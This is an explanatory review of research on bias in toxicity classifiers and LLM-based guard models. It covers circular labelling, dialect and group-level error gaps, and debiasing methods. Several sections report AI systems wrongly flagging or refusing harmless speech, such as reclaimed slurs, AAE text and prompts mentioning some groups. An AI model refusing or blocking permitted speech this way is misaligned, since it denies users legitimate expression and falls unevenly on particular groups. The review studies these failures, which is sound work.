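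The test cannot detect a shared error. For example, suppose Perspective wrongly flags 20 of 100 harmless posts in AAE. A classifier trained on Perspective's labels flags the same 20, while one trained on labels from AAE speakers flags only five of them.

| New classifier trained on | Errors according to AAE speakers | Errors according to Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective's labels | 20 | 0 |
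| AAE speakers' labels | 5 | 15 |

A classifier that copied every mistake gets a perfect score on this test, while one that corrected most of them gets a lower score. The same problem arises with missed abuse. If Perspective misses a politely worded insult, the insult stays in the training data, and Perspective will also miss similar insults that a language model produces.

Human labels can expose the problem. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate text that their models had written and found that, after strong detoxification, most passages that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false positives. Among the most heavily detoxified model's passages that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". They also gave this model AAE and white-aligned tweets to continue. Perspective rated at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the AAE tweets and 14% of the white-aligned ones. Human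 raters gave the two sets of continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer who saw only Perspective's ratings might have filtered the training data even more strictly to close a gap that human raters did not find.

Researchers don't yet know how much errors grow as they pass through the loop. Hartmann and colleagues argue from the literature and did not test the loop itself. A new classifier can avoid some of its predecessor's mistakes, especially if it has learned more about language from other text.

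### Scores that changed without notice

A classifier used for labelling or grading can itself change. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that tests whether language models produce toxic text, contains about 100,000 web sentences that researchers selected and labelled using Perspective's scores in 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same text in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). About 10,000 prompts, which are the opening halves of the sentences, had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed from non-toxic to toxic. The paper reports a net fall of 49% in toxic prompts, although its published counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement explaining the change.

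If Jigsaw had corrected wrongful flags, the lower scores may well have been an improvement. The study did not break down the changes by group, so it doesn't show whether gaps in error rates narrowed. But correcting Perspective would not have removed the old mistakes from classifiers already trained on its 2020 scores.

The change also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, had scored 37 models at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the models' text, 24 models changed places in the main toxicity ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd, although its share of toxic text fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models barely moved. Researchers comparing a new model's scores with older published ones could easily have mistaken an update to Perspective for progress in reducing toxicity.

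After Perspective closes on 31 December, nobody will be able to rescore texts with it. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Where a dataset has human labels, researchers can compare them with these scores and look for differences in error rates between groups. They cannot use the archive to recover the scores of earlier versions of Perspective. The archive also contains only the texts' identifiers, and some of the texts may no longer be available. Hartmann and colleagues recommend it for historical comparison, not as a standard for new systems.

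### Language models as annotators

Many developers now get labels from a general-purpose language model. For WildGuard, a guard model released in 2024 by the Allen Institute for AI, GPT-4 helped write the training prompts and labelled which prompts and replies were harmful. Using a model for labelling is much cheaper than hiring annotators and spares people from reading abuse. But any mistakes GPT-4 makes about dialect or reclaimed slurs pass to the guard model.

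Asking the same model repeatedly is no substitute for asking many people. In *Personas with Attitudes* (2024), Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher had two small open models label 571 posts from a 2021 study by Sap and colleagues. Across 1,000 runs with the same prompt, each model's agreement with the human majority varied little. It varied much more when each prompt described a different person, such as a retired Auckland resident or a biomedical engineer. The personas' effects were consistent when the researchers repeated the runs, so the choice of persona can systematically change the labels.

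The best evidence suggests that these models reflect some groups' views only slightly more than others'. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with those of individual human annotators on four datasets covering toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, using three prompts for each. At most, the models were about 5% more likely to agree with one demographic group than with another, and the favoured group varied. They agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among the human annotators predicted a model's agreement with them far better than their gender, race or education did. Brown and colleagues concluded that under-representing particular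 groups' views is not a substantial concern when models label data.

This is good evidence against a large, general bias towards majority views. It does not show whether the models wrongly flag some groups' speech more often, because the study grouped results by who labelled a text, not by who wrote it or whom it mentioned. If few of the texts were in AAE, even a large difference on those would barely change the overall figure. The study also combined all non-white annotators into one group, which could hide differences between, say, Black and Asian annotators.

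Within each dataset, the three models generally leaned towards the same groups, even though each came from a different company. A developer who labels data with one company's model and checks the labels with another's may therefore miss errors that both models make. Labels from people who know the dialect or belong to the group would be a more independent check.

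## Do guard models built on large language models still treat groups unevenly?

Guard models still treat groups unevenly in published tests, though not always in the same way as older classifiers. They often flag reclaimed slurs, and one version of Llama Guard wrongly flagged texts about non-Christian religions more often than other texts. The most tightly controlled experiment tested general-purpose language models rather than dedicated guards, and some of them missed hateful statements about women but caught the same statements about other groups.

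### How a guard model reaches a verdict

An older toxicity classifier learns what counts as harmful mostly from labelled examples. A guard model starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of ordinary text. Its developer then trains it on a far smaller set of safety examples, and often adds a written policy to the prompt for the model to apply. In principle, this should help with some of the older problems. A model trained on many sentences in which people call themselves gay needs fewer safety examples to learn that the word can be harmless. But ordinary text also contains prejudice, and skewed safety examples could lead the model to associate the word with harm again.

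Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, describe how several guards work. Google's ShieldGemma receives a text and a policy, and the score depends on how likely the model is to answer "Yes", meaning that the text breaks the policy:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

A platform can change the policy without retraining the model. ShieldGemma's hate speech policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, so it is unclear how the policy applies to a reclaimed slur. Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses 14 hazard categories from a public standard. Its hate category covers content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. WildGuard's developers organised its training data into 13 kinds of harm, but the model outputs only yes or no, so a user can't see which kind it detected.

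A published policy gives the rules, but it doesn't show who labelled the safety examples, whether the labellers understood African American English, or whether the developer compared error rates between groups.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guards with between 110 million and 20 billion parameters. ShieldGemma covered four categories of harm, while NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety covered 23. The study broke down errors by type of harm, not by group. About 85% of the test texts, including all the harmless ones, came from RealToxicityPrompts and were labelled using Perspective's scores, so this test has the circularity described earlier.

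### The same sentence about seven groups

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested whether language models apply the same standard to every group. They used 421 templates (325 hateful and 96 harmless) from HateCheck, a suite of short test cases. Each template had a version for each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. In September 2026, the researchers asked four general-purpose models from Chinese companies to label each sentence as hateful or non-hateful and give a brief reason.

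Across the whole of HateCheck, every model had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. To see whether the remaining errors fell evenly, Wang and Song calculated an excess error for each group g:

Δ(g) = (1/|T|) × Σₜ [e(t,g) − (1/6) × Σₕ e(t,h)]

T is the set of templates, and |T| is its size. The error e(t,g) is 1 if the model misjudges template t for group g, and 0 otherwise. The second sum covers the other six groups, h. If a model misses a hateful template only when it is about women, the template contributes 1 to the sum for women. If the model also misses the version about one other group, the template contributes 5/6. If it misses all seven versions, the template contributes 0, because the sentence is equally hard for every group. The calculation is done separately for hateful and harmless templates.

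| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses for women, in percentage points | Missed templates with contrasting reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 | 22 of 30 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 | 9 of 16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 | 4 of 6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 | 0 of 2 |

Across 325 templates, Hy4 missed about 27 more statements about women than about the average other group, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. MiniMax's gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The problem is not new, since the BERT classifier trained on the Davidson dataset had a similar but much larger weakness on sentences about women.

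The last column of the table compares the models' stated reasons. Wang and Song counted a contrast when a model's stated reason treated the sentence about women as personal or as not targeting a group, but cited protected status for at least one other group in the same template. For example, Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but described the same sentence with "trans people" as hate speech against a group. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, so Wang and Song treat these reasons as evidence of the model's stated standard.

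Ordinary English usage may explain part of the contrast. "That woman" is a normal way to refer to one person, but speakers would often leave out "trans" when referring to a trans person, so a reader might reasonably be more likely to see "that trans person" as part of an attack on a group. But this can't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which plainly refers to women in general.

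Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant.

GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of its 13 wrongful flags for Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared identical templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8), or about three or four of the 96 harmless templates. With four models, seven groups and two kinds of error, one or two intervals would probably exclude zero by chance, so this gap is only weak evidence of uneven treatment. The gaps for women in Hy4 and DeepSeek are much harder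 to dismiss as chance.

### Other tests of who is protected

Wang and Song also cite David Rozado's 2023 audit of OpenAI's moderation system, which reported that it treated hostile statements differently depending on the group they targeted. Fasching and Lelkes's *Model-Dependent Moderation* later compared seven systems, including OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Perspective and several general models. Each test sentence combined "all" or "some", the name of a group and a hateful phrase. According to their summary from the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems agreed more on sexual orientation, race and gender than on education, personal interests and class, and disagreed widely about statements on Christians. Agreement doesn't show that the systems protect a group well, since they could all miss the same attacks.

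Chatbots can also treat groups unevenly when they, rather than a separate classifier, refuse requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts mentioning Jewish people. Khorramrouz and Levy (2026) found in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* that whether models refused to generate harmful content depended on the group it targeted.

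### Wrongful flags on comments and film plots

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested a dedicated guard model, Llama Guard, alongside Perspective, the moderation services of Google and OpenAI, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. They used about 568,000 texts, of which about 445,000 were comments in which human raters had marked the groups mentioned. The texts also included tweets, template sentences and plot summaries of films and television episodes. The researchers treated a summary as harmless if the film or episode had an age rating suitable for 13-year-olds.

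For services that return a yes-or-no flag, they measured speech suppression as

suppression(g) = FPR(g) / FPR(all texts).

A value of 2 means that harmless texts about a group are twice as likely to be flagged as harmless texts overall. The researchers also used a regression to estimate how mentioning each group changed the odds of a wrongful flag, with the other groups mentioned, text length, slurs and type of dataset held constant. For Llama Guard, the two approaches gave very different results:

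| Group mentioned | Odds of a wrongful flag in the whole collection, compared with texts that don't mention the group | Suppression on templates only |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Christian religions | 5.4 times | 0.71 |
| White people | 3.3 times | 1.15 |
| Non-white people | 2.4 times | 1.75 |
| Women | 2.1 times | 0.15 |
| LGBT people | 2.0 times | 0.89 |
| Men | 1.4 times | 0.16 |
| Straight people | 1.0 times | 0.41 |
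| Disabled people | 0.8 times | 0.16 |
| Christians | 0.8 times | 0.27 |

The two columns use different scales, but they clearly differ for non-Christian religions, which had the highest odds in the full collection. Llama Guard flagged harmless templates about these religions less often than average. What people write about them therefore seems to matter more than their names. This agrees with Wang and Song's finding that most gaps in wrongful flags shrink when the wording stays the same.

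The dataset's labels may also exaggerate the gap. Proebsting and colleagues read 50 texts that Llama Guard flagged but the older moderation datasets, mostly comments and tweets, labelled harmless. They found politics in 26, religion in 16 and bias against a named group in 18. The gap would look too large if biased texts labelled harmless were more common among the comments about Muslims or Jews.

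Among the film, television and other longer texts, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged those about men at five times the average rate. Claude wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts about men. Violence is a likely reason, since it appeared in 29 of the 50 wrongful flags the researchers read for OpenAI's service and 32 of the 50 for Claude. If stories about men contain more fighting, a filter for violence will flag them more often even if it doesn't react to the word "man". Whatever the reason, screenwriters can have harmless plot summaries blocked. Proebsting and colleagues measured only wrongful flags, so their study can't show whether any of these systems protects women less than other groups.

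### Strictness and sensitivity to groups

Some models flag almost everything, which can look like a reaction to particular groups. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on the same 200 ToxiGen statements about groups, half harmful and half harmless.

| Model | Harmless statements flagged | Harmful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 0% |
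| Gemma 2 9B | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 72% |

Llama 3.1 and Mistral flagged a harmless sentence about how hard but freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo did not flag a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

Llama's 94% doesn't show that group names trigger its flags, because it also flagged every harmless item in a test of everyday moral judgements, most of which had nothing to do with identity. Its flags also depended on the answer format. The models answered "A" to flag an item and "B" to let it through. When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's rate of wrongful flags fell from 100% to 42% on the moral judgements and from 97% to 33% on another set of harmless prompts. Hu didn't repeat the swap on ToxiGen or report errors for each group.

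Hu also tested four dedicated guards, using six of the seven benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones, while ShieldGemma wrongly flagged 3.8% and missed 50.2%. The general models wrongly flagged 32.9% and missed 18.2% on average. Either guard could flag one group's harmless posts at twice its average rate and still flag fewer than one in ten. Uneven protection from abuse may be a bigger concern for these two guards, but Hu's results can't show which groups are targeted in the abuse they miss.

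### Reclaimed slurs

A guard model with a low average error rate can still perform very badly on one kind of speech. WildGuard wrongly flagged 13.1% of harmless items in Hu's test, but Chance and Chang found that it flagged every reclaimed slur they tested. Their 300 posts included 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur and a sexist one. At least five members of the relevant community had annotated each post, and in about 59% of posts the majority considered the slur reclaimed. Chance and Chang compared the output of four guard models and four general models with these judgements.

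No system agreed well with the annotators, and all did worst on the n-word. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and zero means no better than chance. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached only 0.04. Agreement was highest for the sexist slur. Chance and Chang suggest that the systems may recognise its reclaimed use better because that use is widespread outside the community the slur originally targeted. They stress that their results can't establish the cause.

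The comparison was also unequal because the annotators assumed that the author belonged to the relevant group when judging each slur, while WildGuard and Llama Guard had only the text. The text alone doesn't always show whether a slur is meant in a friendly way. WildGuard, like the guards in the multilingual tests, is also meant mainly for conversations with chatbots. The results are therefore a poor measure of how well each guard does its intended job, but a platform that uses one to moderate posts would face the same problems.

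ShieldGemma did somewhat better when Chance and Chang added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. Its F1 for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to generally lower scores, not to a better understanding of the posts, and warn that the change could let more real abuse through.

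### Fifty varieties of English

Dialect remains a problem for classifiers that judge other kinds of harm. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 disinformation detectors on 50 varieties of English, including AAE, Jamaican and Nigerian English. It used grammatical rules to convert true and false claims from standard American English into these varieties, producing about 195,000 examples. Because the claim stays the same, a change in the verdict probably comes from the dialect. However, rule-based rewrites can miss the slang and context of real speech.

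Most detectors trained only on standard English did slightly worse on human-written texts after these were rewritten in other dialects, with F1 typically falling by 1.4 to 3.6 points. For 33 of the 50 varieties, the main problem was that detectors missed more disinformation, rather than wrongly flagging more texts. The detectors handled rewritten AI-generated texts about as well as the originals. Lucas and colleagues suggest that AI-generated disinformation contains other clues that remain when the dialect changes.

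The zero-shot language models, which received instructions but no training on the task, did much worse. On average, they wrongly flagged more texts in every dialect tested than in standard English. However, some of these results are hard to reconcile. The paper reports that Mistral 7B had an F1 of 78.3% on dialect texts but missed 99.3% of the disinformation in them. These figures can't describe the same set of answers, because F1 was averaged equally over true and false claims, and a model that missed that much disinformation would score at most about 51%.

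These detectors check whether claims are false, so they are also not general safety guards. Grammar should not affect whether a claim is false, but dialect can change what a word means in hate speech.

### What links the gaps to training data?

Lucas and colleagues provide the clearest evidence because they trained the same kinds of detectors on different data. After training on dialect texts alone, the detectors wrongly flagged more texts in 43 of the 50 varieties. After training on both dialect texts and standard English, they did so in all 50, and FPR rose by an average of 11.3 points. An older detector, dEFEND, accounted for much of that average, with an increase of 43.5 points. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, wrongly flagged more dialect texts after training on dialect alone but missed more disinformation in them after training on both. Training data can therefore change both the size of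 an error gap and whether speakers face wrongful flags or missed harm. However, none of these detectors was a guard built on a large language model.

OpenAI's moderation service offers weaker evidence. Its developers had trained it on sentence templates containing group names. When Proebsting and colleagues tested it on similar templates, suppression was almost zero for seven of the nine groups, but 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people. The training templates may have helped the seven groups, but the researchers had no version trained without them for comparison. They also found large gaps between groups on other texts.

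For dedicated guard models, the link between uneven errors and training data is still an inference. WildGuard may flag reclaimed slurs because of its safety examples, its base model or the mismatch between social media posts and chatbot requests. The gaps for women appeared in models from three companies. Those models might have learned from similar text, but Wang and Song didn't examine their training data.

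Written policies can also create gaps between groups without any change to the training data. HateCheck's definition lists national and ethnic origin as protected characteristics but not immigration status. When Wang and Song added this definition to the prompt, Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 hateful statements that it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list.

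## Does changing the training data change who is misjudged?

Changing the training data changes which groups a classifier misjudges. The effect was large in one experiment on machine-translated prompts and modest on real tweets. These experiments test whether the data caused the error gap between groups, as well as whether a repair works. If researchers change only the data and the gap shrinks, the data caused at least part of it. The Wikipedia repair showed this for identity terms, and later studies run the same test on dialect.

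### The same prompt in six kinds of English

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, audited filters that screen prompts for image generators. They took 4,616 prompts in standard American English, 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless, and used the language model GPT-5.4 to rewrite each one in five dialects, producing 23,080 dialect prompts. Each dialect prompt describes the same picture as its original, so a filter should treat the two alike.

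The table covers OpenAI's moderation service and two open filters, NSFW-T and LatentGuard. Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate, in percent.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 / 28.4 | 3.8 / 62.7 | 0.2 / 70.0 |
| African American (AAE) | 32.4 / 11.9 | 8.1 / 47.6 | 0.1 / 73.1 |
| Chicano | 43.8 / 23.9 | 2.8 / 54.8 | 0.2 / 71.8 |
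| Singaporean | 21.3 / 25.9 | 8.6 / 58.1 | 0.3 / 71.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 / 30.6 | 1.3 / 65.4 | 0.2 / 70.2 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 / 26.8 | 6.5 / 58.3 | 0.2 / 74.6 |

NSFW-T's false positive rate rose from 15.58% in standard English to 43.75% in Chicano English. In African American English, it flagged both harmless and harmful text more often, so wrongful flags doubled and missed harm fell by more than half. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged almost nothing in any variety, but it missed more harm in African American English and Jamaican English than in standard English. OpenAI's service also caught less harm in Bavarian than in standard German (24.1% compared with 31.9%), and slightly less in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic.

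Dialect was not always a disadvantage, as NSFW-T made fewer errors of both kinds in Jamaican English than in standard English. Kim and colleagues describe LatentGuard as over-flagging harmful dialect prompts, but flagging a harmful prompt is correct. The low detection rates for OpenAI's service may be partly due to the test, since more than a third of the "harmful" prompts concern logos, cartoon characters or political subjects, which a general moderation service may not be meant to block.

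### Typing errors as a control

A filter might react to any unusual text, not to dialect in particular. To check this, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard prompts. They adjusted the number of errors until the damaged prompt was about as far from the original as the dialect version was, according to CLIP's numerical representation of the text. They then calculated

bias gap = change in the rate with dialect − change in the rate with typing errors.

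Chicano English raised NSFW-T's false positive rate by 28.17 percentage points, while the matching typing errors lowered it by 0.12, leaving a bias gap of 28.29 points. Unfamiliar spelling therefore can't explain those wrongful flags. It explains more of the harmful text that OpenAI's service missed. That service's detection rate fell by 3.11 points in African American English and 4.60 in Jamaican English, and the matching typing errors alone lowered it by 1.16 and 2.79 points, respectively.

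A bigger worry is that no native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts. In one AAE version, GPT-5.4 turned "exhausted" into "tired as hell". Kim and colleagues had a different model translate the dialect prompts back into standard English, and OpenAI's service gave the same verdict on the original and the back-translation for 98.9% of pairs, which suggests that the meaning survived. But a back-translation can turn "tired as hell" into "exhausted" again, so this check can't show whether GPT-5.4 made the dialect coarser than real speakers would. Coarser wording could inflate the number of wrongful flags, because classifiers react strongly to swear words.

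### Retraining with a little dialect

Kim and colleagues then trained their own filters from DistilBERT, the small language model that NSFW-T is built on. They kept the amount of training data constant and varied only the share in standard English. They put each prompt and its dialect versions in the same set, either training or test, so that a filter couldn't succeed by memorising a paraphrase of a test prompt.

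Their main measure was worst-group accuracy. They split the test prompts in each variety into harmful and harmless, which gave 12 groups, and took the model's accuracy on the group where it did worst. The table shows averages over ten training runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Standard English in the training data | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Average FPR gap, in percentage points |
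|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.04% | 68.17% (17.30) | 11.47 (7.35) |
| 99.5% | 97.72% | 84.58% (19.71) | 5.24 (6.80) |
| 99% | 99.95% | 99.54% (0.99) | 0.12 (0.25) |
| 97.5% | 99.91% | 99.12% (1.48) | 0.19 (0.33) |
| One sixth (all varieties equal) | 100.00% | 99.95% (0.14) | 0.00 (0.00) |

The models caught harmful prompts almost equally well in every variety of English, so the 68.17% probably means that a model trained only on standard English wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts in the dialect it handled worst. The gap nearly vanished once 1% of the training data was in dialect, which by the study's numbers is only about 40 prompts, or eight per dialect.

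This is strong evidence that a lack of dialect data can cause wrongful flags, because the model and the amount of data stayed the same. It is much weaker evidence that 40 examples would repair a real filter, because the task was unusually easy. The harmful prompts came from a safety benchmark, and the harmless ones were photo captions that GPT-5.4 had expanded with photographic keywords, so a model could do well by recognising which source a prompt came from. One harmless prompt ended with "indoor candid food portrait", which became "inside the house" in Chicano English. If the model had learned to treat photographic jargon as a sign that a prompt was harmless, it might flag the new version because the jargon was gone. A few examples would be enough to correct that mistake without teaching the model much about dialect.

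The results also varied greatly between runs, so a developer who trained a single model on standard English might have found a small gap or a very large one. The experiment covers only one small model. Kim and colleagues did not examine the original NSFW-T's training data, so they can't show that the same shortage caused its errors.

The Davidson dataset already has plenty of AAE, but almost all of it is labeled toxic. Adding more AAE with the same labels would probably strengthen the association between AAE and toxicity that causes the problem. In the retraining experiment, by contrast, about half of the prompts in each dialect were harmless and correctly labeled.

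### Balanced sampling and worst-group training

If a team has only a few dialect examples, it can make better use of them during training. Balanced sampling shows the model equal numbers of examples from each group, repeating the rare ones. Worst-group training, also called GroupDRO, goes further by giving more weight to groups on which the model is doing badly. After each step, it updates the weight q of every group g:

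q(g) ← q(g) × exp(η × loss(g)),

and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Kim and colleagues set η to 0.01. If one group's loss stayed at 2.0 and another's at 0.1, the first group's weight would grow almost sevenfold relative to the second's over 100 steps.

When 99.5% of the training data was standard English, the average gap in false positive rates was 5.24 points under ordinary training, 3.00 with balanced sampling, and 2.93 with worst-group training, which also used balanced batches. Kim and colleagues credit the sampling for most of the improvement. But if the runs were independent, the 2.24-point drop from balanced sampling has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so even that drop could be due to chance.

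Better evidence comes from real comments. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, trained BERT on the Civil Comments collection and grouped the comments by toxicity and by whether they mention an identity. Accuracy on the worst group was 61.3% with ordinary training, 72.0% with balanced sampling and 69.9% with worst-group training. Discarding comments until every group was the same size did about as well as balanced sampling (71.8%), so the benefit didn't depend on having more data. But even the best method misjudged more than a quarter of the comments in its worst group, whereas scores on the image prompts were near-perfect.

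All these methods also need labels showing which group each example belongs to, at least for choosing between trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues removed those labels from the validation data, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, averaged over four benchmarks. A team that can't identify AAE or mentions of disabled people would therefore struggle to protect either group.

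Even well-chosen groups can be too broad. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tested models on 16 groups in Civil Comments, then added pairs of identities to make 72. Worst-group performance fell for every method, including worst-group training. A fall is unsurprising, because the 72 groups include the original 16, so their worst score can't be higher. But the result illustrates how a model that handles comments about Black people and comments about women equally well may still do badly on comments about Black women.

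### Repairing classifiers trained on tweets

Several teams have tried to reduce wrongful flags on AAE without collecting new tweets. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training, which leaves the data unchanged. One part of the model converts a tweet into numbers, another uses those numbers to predict toxicity, and an adversary uses them to predict the dialect. Training adjusts the first part so that its numbers help predict toxicity but make the dialect hard for the adversary to predict.

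Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Fairly Accurate*, also left the data unchanged but trained classifiers to be equally accurate on AAE and other tweets.

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared several debiasing methods on the Founta tweets. One discouraged the classifier from relying on dialect. Others kept only a third of the training data, such as the tweets whose labels were hardest for a model to learn. The researchers also had GPT-3 translate the AAE tweets into white-aligned English. If a classifier labelled the translation of a "toxic" tweet harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%.

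The table shows how each method affected the FPR on AAE tweets and overall performance. The baselines differ because the studies used different models and definitions, so the changes matter more than the absolute levels.

| Study and method | Dataset | FPR on AAE tweets | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues: adversarial training | Founta | 20.94% → 17.69% | Accuracy 81.18% → 80.27% |
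| Xia and colleagues: adversarial training | Davidson | 38.27% → 42.59% | Accuracy 91.90% → 90.68% |
| Kovatchev and colleagues: equal accuracy | Davidson | 13.27% → 8.79% | Accuracy 92.03% → 91.50% |
| Zhou and colleagues: discouraging use of dialect | Founta | 16.84% → 16.07% | F1 92.33 → 92.26 |
| Zhou and colleagues: hardest third of the data | Founta | 16.84% → 13.71% | F1 92.33 → 92.61 |
| Zhou and colleagues: relabelling | Founta | 16.84% → 12.69% | F1 92.33 → 91.64 |

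Adversarial training failed on the Davidson dataset, probably because annotators had labelled 97% of its AAE tweets toxic. Only 49 AAE tweets in the test set were labelled harmless, too few to measure the FPR reliably. Even on the Founta data, the model kept some information about dialect, and pushing it to discard more eventually made its accuracy collapse. If AAE tweets are labelled abusive more often than other tweets, dialect helps to predict the labels, so a model that ignores dialect will match them less often.

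The equal-accuracy method lowered the FPR on AAE tweets but raised it on other tweets from 4.63% to 7.26%. The test set contained roughly 60 harmless AAE tweets and 770 other harmless ones, so the method wrongly flagged about three fewer AAE tweets and 20 more of the others. Accuracy is also a poor target here because nearly all the AAE tweets are labeled toxic, so a classifier can raise its accuracy on them mainly by flagging more of them.

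Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with swear words. Discouraging a classifier from relying on them cut the false positive rate (FPR) on tweets containing them from 64.7% to 43.7%. But overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and the FPR on neutral mentions of minority groups rose from 10.2% to 14.0%.

Relabelling the training data lowered the false positive rate on African American English the most, and it also narrowed the gap between Black and white authors, grouped by their stated race. The original classifier flagged Black authors' tweets 1.74 times as often as white authors' tweets, and relabelling lowered this ratio to 1.53. Keeping only the hardest third of the data raised it to 1.84, even though this method had reduced the dialect gap. However, keeping a random third lowered the ratio to 1.60, so much of the difference between methods may be noise.

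The relabelling was also rough. Three researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of them on average. The classifiers that classified the translations were trained on the original labels. GPT-3 sometimes removed swear words as well as the dialect, so a label may have changed because the wording was milder. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice and recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts.

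The drops in performance in the table may be overstated, because all three studies treated the original annotators' labels as correct. If annotators wrongly called "don't be mad if I forget about yo ass" toxic, a classifier that labels it non-toxic is scored as wrong.

### Labels from members of the targeted group

*ModelCitizens* collected labels from members of the groups that posts mention. It took 2,520 mostly machine-written statements from ToxiGen about eight groups, then used GPT-4o to create another 4,302 items by placing the statements in invented Reddit conversations. Each item received six ratings, three from members of the group and three from outsiders.

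The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of items, and outsiders saw harm where members saw none more often than the reverse. With only three raters on each panel, some of this disagreement is due to chance.

The researchers then trained the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on different sets of labels and tested it on 669 items, treating the members' labels as correct.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
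| None (the original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Majority of both panels | 74.9% |
| Group members' | 75.2% |

The model trained on members' labels beat the best existing system tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, by 5.5 points. It improved on the original Llama by 10.9 points, but most of that gain came from training on this kind of material, regardless of who labelled it. Training on outsiders' labels alone improved Llama by 8.0 points. Using members' labels instead added 2.9 points, or about 19 test items, and their advantage over pooled labels was only about two items.

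The improvement also varied by group. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points on items about LGBTQ+ people and by 4.8 on items about Jewish people, and o4-mini was still better on items about Black people. The study doesn't separate wrongful flags from missed harm for each group, and it tests the groups a text mentions, not the dialect it is written in. Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests that better-informed annotators would label fewer tweets in African American English offensive, but they did not train a classifier on the new labels.

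### Wrongful flags or missed abuse?

Better data can reduce both kinds of error, but no dataset decides how to divide the errors that remain. At a given accuracy, fewer wrongful flags usually mean more missed abuse. Treating groups equally doesn't avoid the choice, because equality has several definitions that conflict. For any group,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR),

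where p is the share of the group's posts that are harmful and precision is the share of flags that are correct. As *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) explains, if p differs between two groups, an imperfect classifier can't in general give both the same precision, FPR and FNR.

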